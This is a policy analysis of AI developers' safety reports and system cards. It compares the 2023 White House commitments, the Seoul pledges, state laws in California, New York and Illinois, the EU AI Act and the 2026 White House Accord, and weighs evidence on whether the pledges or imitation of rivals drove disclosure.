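A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

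California requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which settles the question of timing that the White House left open. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have had a weak claim to that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its "experimental" label, once all free users had access. Under the same definition, OpenAI could not have postponed a report on the grounds that only its highest-paying subscribers could use a model.

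The threshold also means a developer can't avoid a report by arguing that other models are better. Company B's strong second-place model, which could escape the July 2023 pledge, needs a report in California if B used enough computing power to train it. It is less clear whether the law covers Company A's cheaper successor, since developers often build cheap models with less computing power. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies rarely publish how much they used. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, since they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

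A company may put the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the White House pledge, a company could withhold a dangerous result without disclosing that it had done so.

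The law sets fewer requirements for quality. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that tested its model badly could therefore comply by summarising the bad tests accurately. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

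Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. A smaller company that published nothing about a frontier model would break the law but could not be fined under this provision. Even for a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the prospect of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

### New York and Illinois

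New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments met her concerns by aligning the law with California's.

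The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same list of required contents as California's law. It also adds two provisions that could matter for model reports. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish the names of those that register. This will show which companies the state regards as covered, though not which models. The office can also consider further publication requirements, so New York could ask for more detailed reports without passing another law.

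Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Large developers there must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it much easier to compare companies. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company published, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the duty to publish transparency reports as well as the safety framework, so for the first time someone outside the company will have to check whether it published its reports on time.

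It is not entirely clear when Illinois begins to require those reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators delayed the safety framework and the audit until 2028 but set no separate date for transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists the reports among the duties that start in 2028. The difference should matter little in practice to companies that already publish for California.

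### Does the European report reach the public?

The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models the closest existing legislation to California's. The two laws cover similar topics but require disclosure to different readers.

Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep detailed technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on it. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, the only one of these disclosures meant for the public. Neither the White House commitments nor the American state laws cover training content.

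Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, companies write a "Safety and Security Model Report" for each model with systemic risk. The report is closer to a full system card than anything the states require, since it covers how the company assessed the risks, what it found, which safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time of release, though it may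 submit a shorter interim version first and the full one within weeks.

Signatories to the code agree to publish a summary of a model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. They need not publish one for a model that is as safe as, or safer than, a model they have already documented. A company could therefore meet its European duties while publishing only a summary of its training data. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

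European fines can be much larger than American ones. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the 3% limit is €300 million. But the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How much of the White House list became law

The table compares what companies promised to report in July 2023 with what the laws require.

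| White House item | Public reports in California, New York and Illinois | Documentation under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Only languages and types of output | Yes, for regulators and business customers |
| Limitations | Not required | Yes, for regulators and business customers |
| Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Yes: intended uses and general restrictions | Yes, for regulators and business customers |
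| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Large developers only, and only for catastrophic risks | Yes, for models with systemic risk; to regulators |
| Societal risks such as fairness and bias | Not required | Methods for detecting bias in the data; to regulators |
| Results of adversarial testing | Only where they form part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | A description of the testing, for models with systemic risk; to regulators |
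| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Large developers only: steps taken under the safety framework | Yes, for models with systemic risk; to regulators |

The state laws kept only one of the seven items, on uses, more or less intact. They omitted fairness and bias, which Mitchell and colleagues had made central to the model card in 2018, and limitations, the item on which Wang and colleagues had marked OpenAI down. A large developer could therefore publish a legally sufficient report on a model that is unreliable in medicine and unfair to job applicants without mentioning either problem.

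The states' safety provisions resemble the Seoul commitments more than the White House text. California's safety framework includes the thresholds, safeguards and internal governance that the Seoul signatories had promised. The duty to report how far outside evaluators were involved resembles clause VIII but is stricter, because it applies to each new model. If such a rule had been in force in April 2025, Google would have found it much harder to leave unclear who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

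This resemblance does not show that the law was modeled on the Seoul text, because leading companies had frameworks before Seoul. California's finding that these companies already published frameworks voluntarily reappears almost word for word in New York's bill, so the states were also codifying existing practice. They wrote the frameworks into law rather than the fuller list of report contents that the White House had negotiated. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports.

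### The Accord of September 2026

While the states were turning part of the earlier promises into law, the federal government returned to voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. After a White House meeting with the leading companies in August, the administration kept a framework for such models private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

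Then, on 29 September, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On its single page the companies agree to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
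- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

None of these layers requires a company to publish anything. The fourth layer's reports go to directors, and the companies did not promise to release the auditor's findings. In the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the nearest thing to public reporting is a statement that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". A company might cite a system card as one way of doing that, but failing to publish one would hardly break the promise.

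In other ways the Accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which had no outside check on a company's internal controls and gave the board no role. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet regularly to set standards themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

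The Accord does not appear to replace the 2023 commitments. The companies intended those to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the Accord is voluntary. Eleven of the 16 companies that made the earlier commitments, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the Accord, while xAI signed only the Accord. The five companies that signed both are still formally committed to publishing reports, but the Accord doesn't mention reports. A company asked about a missing report could now point to its auditor instead.

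The Accord's signatories accept that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring includes many of the same principles, such as risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. The bill could affect model reports because California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws without requiring public reports itself, reporting would again depend on developers' voluntary promises.

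In October, California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which could give outside assessments a firmer standard than the Accord does. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. They include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, the agency best placed to enforce the old pledges.

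### What a launch-day card can still show

Once the law requires a report, its appearance is poor evidence that a pledge worked. In a hypothetical example, a company that takes its pledge seriously publishes a card on launch day 90% of the time, and a company that ignores its pledge does so 50% of the time, for other reasons. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, seeing a launch-day card should raise the probability that it takes its pledge seriously to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%. If a law raises both rates to 98%, the same card leaves the probability at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.98) = 50%. A legally required card is also poor evidence of peer emulation, because companies that would never have copied their rivals publish too.

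The change did not happen on a single day. The table sets five earlier examples of flagship releases against the legal timetable.

| Model | Release | First safety report | EU rules for new models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later | Not yet in effect | Bill under consideration |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 42 days later | Not yet in effect | Bill under consideration |
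| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | In effect for five days | Bill under consideration |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | In effect | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | In effect | In force |

Both late reports came before any of these duties applied, and all three on-time reports came after the European rules took effect. The law seems to have had an effect, but five releases are too few to establish that. The EU did not require a public card, and OpenAI's earlier habits and the criticism of Google could also explain the on-time reports. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is the least informative about voluntary behaviour, because by then California required a report if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

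xAI is a similar case. Its launch-day cards began in the month California enacted its law, so those from 2026 are very weak evidence that the Seoul pledge had any lasting influence.

Even with legal duties in place, a company must have some other reason to report on bias, limitations or jailbreaks in more detail than the states require, or to publish a card for a model below the threshold. Google publishes cards for its cheaper Flash models, which may be below the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how much computation went into them. Customer demand explains the emphasis on capabilities in xAI's Grok 4.5 card better than the law does, since no state requires that emphasis.

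The laws do not require sections on fairness and limitations, so those would be the first to go if companies shorten their reports to the statutory list over the next few years. Their disappearance would suggest that neither the 2023 pledge nor the example of rivals was enough to sustain them. If they survive, something other than a legal duty must be keeping them there. Readers would have to compare the contents of successive cards to find out, since counting the cards or checking their dates would no longer help.

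## Government pledges or imitation of rivals: comparing the evidence

The best evidence of why companies report voluntarily comes from the period between July 2023 and the end of 2025, before California's reporting duty took effect. Some developers had signed the White House commitments, some only the Seoul ones, and others neither, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. If the pledges changed behaviour, the signatories' reporting should have improved more than that of other developers.

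### Counting the reports

The table counts companies that published safety-test results for their flagship model, even if they published them late. It uses the same loose standard as the earlier count for Seoul signatories and leaves out Microsoft, whose main AI products ran on OpenAI's models. The last column counts a company if the results for any of its 2025 flagships were public by the end of that year.

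| Group | Flagship in July 2023 | Flagship at end of 2024 | Any flagship of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories of July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI) | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Signed only in Seoul (Mistral, xAI) | No models yet | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Signed neither (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Four of the six White House signatories had reported safety tests before they signed, so it is fairer to compare only the companies that had no such results in July 2023. Of the two signatories in that group, Amazon had started reporting by the end of 2024 and Inflection had not. None of the five other companies had started. Comparing all the companies makes the gap look much larger, with five of the six signatories reporting at the end of 2024 and none of the others.

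That is very weak evidence. If signing made no difference and exactly one of these seven companies was going to start publishing, the chance that it would be one of the two signatories is 2/7, or 29%. Even the most favourable result possible for the pledge, in which Amazon and Inflection both started and nobody else did, would have had a 1/21 chance of happening by luck. That is about 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

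A year later the gap had disappeared, with one of the two signatories and three of the other five reporting. xAI published its late card for Grok 4. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 described attacks on the model and compared its resistance with that of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 without safety results and published some in September, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the paper. *Nature*'s news coverage said the company had added detail on safety in response to reviewers, so they, rather than a government or a rival, seem to have prompted the disclosure.

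The table has two other weaknesses. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not released a model by July 2023, so they have no earlier reporting to compare, and new companies may report less until they have the staff. The result also depends on the date chosen. DeepSeek included safety tests in its first language-model paper, in January 2024, but not in its report on V3 that December. Alibaba compared harmful answers from Qwen2 with those of rival models in mid-2024, but apparently published nothing similar for Qwen 3. Companies outside the pledges reported intermittently, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI reported on nearly every flagship model.

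A stricter count gives a similar result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no items. One item covers whether the company tested its flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI passed. They include three of the six White House signatories in the sample, neither of the two Seoul-only signatories, and one of the five companies that had signed neither pledge. If the four passes were distributed at random among the 13 companies, White House signatories would have received at least three of them 22% of the time (155 of 715 possible combinations).

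The gap is wider for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products, and only seven, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, have system cards that deal with catastrophic risks. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while Moonshot and Manus had it in one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House pledge, but they have also written the longest cards since 2023, so the gap is as consistent with the selection effect as with an effect of the pledge.

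### Signs of copying

None of the three government texts uses the term "system card". The White House asked for "reports" and the G7 for "transparency reports", so a company that adopted "system card" probably took the term from other developers. Anthropic called its documents model cards for Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, then switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, almost two years after OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. Google and Meta have kept "model card".

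Anthropic's change of name for its reports is weak evidence of imitation, because they already covered safeguards and dangerous capabilities under the old name. The many tests that companies share are better evidence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, wrote virology questions that appear in 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. xAI also credited OpenAI and Anthropic for two of its other tests. But the three companies may have chosen SecureBio's questions because they were the best available, without taking an interest in one another's cards.

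Outside evaluators can carry methods from one company to another in the same way. The Alignment Research Center tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before the pledges existed. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once one developer has published Apollo's findings, a second developer that hires Apollo can easily add a similar section to its own card. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. The models Anthropic tested included GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI had declined to write a card.

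The best numerical evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who measured how often pairs of companies received the same score on an item. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85 of 100 items. OpenAI scored 35 overall and Anthropic 46, so they would have matched on about 51 items if each had independently chosen what to disclose (0.35 × 0.46 + 0.65 × 0.54 ≈ 0.51). Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did.

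The figure is less impressive than it looks, because some items are easy for every company to disclose and others are unattractive to all of them. Every company published terms of use, for example, and none measured how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. xAI and Midjourney disclosed almost nothing, so they matched on 88 items, more than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Two companies that each score 14 out of 100 must agree on at least 72 items. Alibaba and DeepSeek also matched on 88.

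The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, though they thought it might coordinate how members meet their voluntary commitments. Their explanation is that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That is a form of peer emulation, since each company only needs to avoid looking worse than its rivals.

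Forum guidance doesn't necessarily lead to disclosure either. Google, a founding member, told Wan and colleagues that it endorsed the Forum's method for measuring the computation used in training, but it declined to publish the figure, to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers.

If companies were copying one another's reports closely, the reports should have become more alike. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared reports on five frontier models with 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Most of that variety must come from the Hugging Face cards, but the five frontier reports also differed in emphasis. OpenAI gave the most space to safety tests, Meta emphasised environmental impact and safeguards, and Anthropic included sections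 on the model's welfare.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that developers were still reporting inconsistent sets of tests. Across some 100,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Two companies can therefore publish numbers under the same test name that nobody can compare. Developers seem to have copied the idea of a safety report, and often the choice of tests, much more than the way to write the report.

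There is little direct testimony about why developers began publishing reports. OpenAI said in June 2023 that it published cards partly to illustrate its practices to others, and the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks criticised xAI in 2025 for breaking with what other major developers did. Both treated reporting as an industry norm. No developer appears to have said publicly that it started because a rival had, which is unsurprising because companies prefer to present their safety work as their own idea.

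### Did lapses spread as well?

If companies copy good reporting, they might also copy bad reporting. The main cases of late or missing reports in 2025 were close together, at OpenAI in February and April, Google in March and xAI in July. Meta also published a thin card for Llama 4 in April. But none of these companies cited a rival in its defense, and OpenAI's delay with GPT-4o a year earlier had not been followed by an obvious wave of imitators. Google, OpenAI and xAI also returned to prompt reporting at about the same time, when the European rules were arriving and critics were paying attention. A common cause is at least as plausible as imitation.

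Safeguard policies provide the clearest mechanism for lapses to spread between developers. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A less careful competitor could therefore lower OpenAI's standard. The Future of Life Institute found that by 2026 four companies had weakened their pause promises, which may be an example of this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so it is an interested party.

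Companies moved in different directions in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with Meta rising from sixth to fourth place and xAI falling from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek received failing grades, and two of the three had signed the Seoul commitments. All four White House signatories among the nine companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind.

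These grades cover governance and existing harms as well as reporting, so they are only a rough guide to system cards. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), is more specific. Its reviewers found a clear divide between the same three companies and the rest, partly because of limited disclosure. Meta was in the lower group despite having signed both the White House and Seoul commitments.

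### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running independent measure of what AI developers disclose. Only part of it concerns safety reports, since it also covers training data, computation, distribution and use. Its average went from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then back to 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed their methods each time:

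- In 2023 they collected public information on ten companies themselves.
- In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did.
- In 2025 they rewrote most of the items, so that only nine of the 100 stayed exactly the same, and often made them stricter. Seven of the 23 companies they contacted submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the material for six others.

The 2023 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is a useful baseline because the models it scored from July signatories were flagships released before the companies signed. Amazon's Titan Text and Inflection-1 both scored zero on the risks topic, which supports the earlier conclusion that neither company had reported safety tests.

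Six companies appear in all three editions. Five of them signed the White House commitments in July 2023. The sixth, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells to businesses, signed neither those nor the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall, 2023 | Overall, 2024 | Overall, 2025 | Risk items met, 2023 | Risk items met, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 29% | 60% |
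| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 29% | 20% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 57% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 57% | 60% |
| Average of the five signatories | 38 | 50 | 38 | 34% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs (signed neither) | 25 | 75 | 66 | 29% | 60% |

The signatories' average rose by about 12 points in the first year and then fell by almost as much. Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic and Meta in 2025. The table uses the higher score for each, 46 and 31, because these are consistent with the published averages.

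The 2024 rise in scores came mainly from the researchers asking companies for information, not from the pledge. AI21 Labs gained 50 points that year without signing anything. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 items in response to the researchers' request. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that scores on the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, rose less than scores on data and other inputs or on distribution and use. A university questionnaire with a public score attached apparently led companies to disclose more in a few months than the White House commitments had.

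But the effect did not last. The White House signatories Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in 2025, and Stability AI, another signatory, did not reply. Anthropic did not submit a report either, though it discussed its scores with the researchers at length. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

Because the items changed so much, a lower score in 2025 doesn't prove that a company disclosed less. Some direct comparisons do show a decline, however. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. The GPT-4 system card explained how OpenAI detects misuse and what penalties it applies, whereas the o3 card gives much less detail. Meta set out the categories of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4.

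System cards can also mention a topic without telling readers much about it. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI supported several of its answers about training data with passages from the o3 system card. In one, the company said it used "rigorous filtering" to maintain the quality of its data. The researchers gave OpenAI no point for this because it did not describe the filtering.

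In 2025, the six White House signatories scored an average of 48 and the other seven companies 35, but differences in their types of customer explain much of the gap.

| Main customers | White House signatories | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 67 (Amazon, IBM) | 69 (AI21 Labs, Writer) |
| Consumers, or both | 38 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI) | 21 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI) |

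Signing made no visible difference among companies that sell mainly to businesses, but among the others, signatories scored 17 points higher. Individual scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and Amazon at 39, but the averages suggest that customer demand matters at least as much as a pledge. Business customers take on a model's risks when they build on it, so they have reason to ask about them. The two Seoul-only signatories, Mistral and xAI, averaged 16, less than the companies in their row that had signed nothing.

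The *AI Transparency Atlas* seems to contradict these results. Mamirov and colleagues built a program that searches the web for a model's documentation and uses three language models to classify each topic as covered in detail, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Most providers scored below 60%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, but xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index.

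The two projects measured different things. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while the Index gives most of its points to other subjects. The Index also judged xAI on Grok 3, which had no safety report, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also examined Grok 4.1, which did. xAI's high Atlas score is therefore evidence of a real change when it belatedly began publishing model cards, though the three language models that did the scoring may be more lenient than a team of researchers. Across all 50 models, the most points were lost on tests of deception, hallucination and child safety.

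*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) bears more directly on the White House pledge to report on fairness and bias. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and found that reporting on bias was sparse, often superficial and declining. In interviews, developers said their companies gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or were required by law. The sample goes well beyond the signatories, so it can't show that any particular company broke its promise. Still, if the pledge had strongly affected the industry, reporting on bias should have grown.

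### What voluntary programmes did in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary programmes for decades, mostly in environmental policy. The best evidence comes from the US chemical industry, because the law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Researchers could therefore see what companies did before joining a programme, and what the companies that stayed out did.

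In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join the 33/50 programme, which asked them to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and they faced no penalty if they fell short. The EPA announced that the programme had met its final target a year early.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 chemical companies between 1991 and 1993. They estimated what made a company likely to join, such as the value of public recognition or the hope of avoiding liability and stricter rules. They used those estimates to separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that joined and those that did not. After this correction, participants still cut their releases significantly more than they otherwise would have. The programme also reduced their short-run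 profits but improved investors' long-term expectations.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a wider range of companies and data up to 1995. (This is Neha Khanna; the earlier study was by Madhu Khanna.) Releases had been falling before the programme began, and after allowing for that trend, they could not credit the programme with the reductions. The baseline had made the programme look better because companies received credit for cuts made between 1988 and 1991, before anyone had asked them to join.

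OpenAI's count of system cards has the same problem, because it starts from the White House commitments but includes a practice the company had begun in 2022. The disagreement between the two studies is also a reason for caution about method. Both corrected for selection but still reached different conclusions about a programme with a numerical target and yearly data on every participant, and nobody has comparable data on system cards.

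Responsible Care was an industry scheme, closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to a government pledge. The main American chemical trade association launched it in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and public communication, but in its early years the scheme had no outside inspection and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work.

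A later, more critical study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The selection effect also seems to have been the opposite of the one in AI. Lenox and Nash (2003) found that Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than their peers, presumably because they had the most to gain from a good reputation.

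These results apply only partly to AI. Pollution is expensive to reduce, whereas a company that already tests its models can publish a report cheaply. A missing report is also easier to notice than a toxic release. Both differences should make reporting pledges work better than environmental ones. But a company can publish a poor report, and the chemical studies suggest that companies will do so when nobody checks.

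### The best case for the pledges

Supporters of pledges can point out that the White House signatories reported more regularly than anyone else, that Amazon went from publishing no safety results to publishing a fairly full report on Nova, and that signatories outscored other companies that don't mainly serve businesses by 17 points. The pledges also helped critics get answers from Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may have slowed a decline in reporting too, since companies under growing pressure to launch quickly might have reported much less without them.

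The strongest objection to crediting the pledges is that four of the six signatories in the count were already reporting. Amazon had other reasons to publish, and Inflection made the same promise with no visible result. By 2025, two developers that had signed neither pledge had also published safety tests. The pledges may have slowed a decline in reporting, but this is very hard to test because nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without a promise. Meta's record is the hardest to reconcile with this argument, because Meta signed both pledges and its score on risk items fell from 57% to 20%.

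### The best case for copying, and for both

Emulation explains several things that the pledges can't. OpenAI published its card before the White House text, and Anthropic published a long report four months after OpenAI's card. Developers then shared a name, tests and evaluators that no government had specified. Moonshot had made no promise to Western governments, yet it reported tests of its model beside results for its competitors. Emulation would also lead companies to cluster in the middle of a ranking, as the Forum members did.

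The main difficulty is telling imitation apart from similar responses to shared conditions. Companies that hire from the same pool, buy tests from the same suppliers and expect the same European rules will write similar reports even if they never read one another's. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the EU's code of practice had listed it as a systemic risk. To someone unaware of the code, the addition might have looked like copying from a rival. Imitation also doesn't explain why Alibaba and Mistral, which could see the same system cards as everyone else, apparently published no safety tests for their 2025 flagship models.

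The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A pledge may discourage leading companies from abandoning their cards, and other developers may then follow their lead. Conversely, a government can ask for a report more easily once a respected company has shown that publishing one does no harm. OpenAI's cards and the White House list seem to have influenced each other in this way.

If rivals copy signatories, comparing signatories with everyone else will understate what the pledges did. For example, if rivals copy half of a 10-point improvement, the comparison will show an effect of only 5 points. Lyon and Maxwell (2007) made a similar point about pollution programmes in *Environmental Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, arguing that lessons can spread to companies that never joined and make a useful programme look ineffective.

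The argument can explain any result, because improvement by signatories alone counts as the pledge working and improvement by everyone counts as the pledge spreading. To be testable, it has to predict that a new item will appear first in a pledge, then in signatories' reports, and only later in their rivals' reports. Testing models for weapons risks doesn't fit that order, because OpenAI had reported on it for GPT-4 before the White House asked. Outside checks on whether a company follows its own policy would be a better test, because the Seoul text included them and the earlier White House text did not. Nobody seems to have traced when each developer first reported on such checks, though the documents needed to do so are public.
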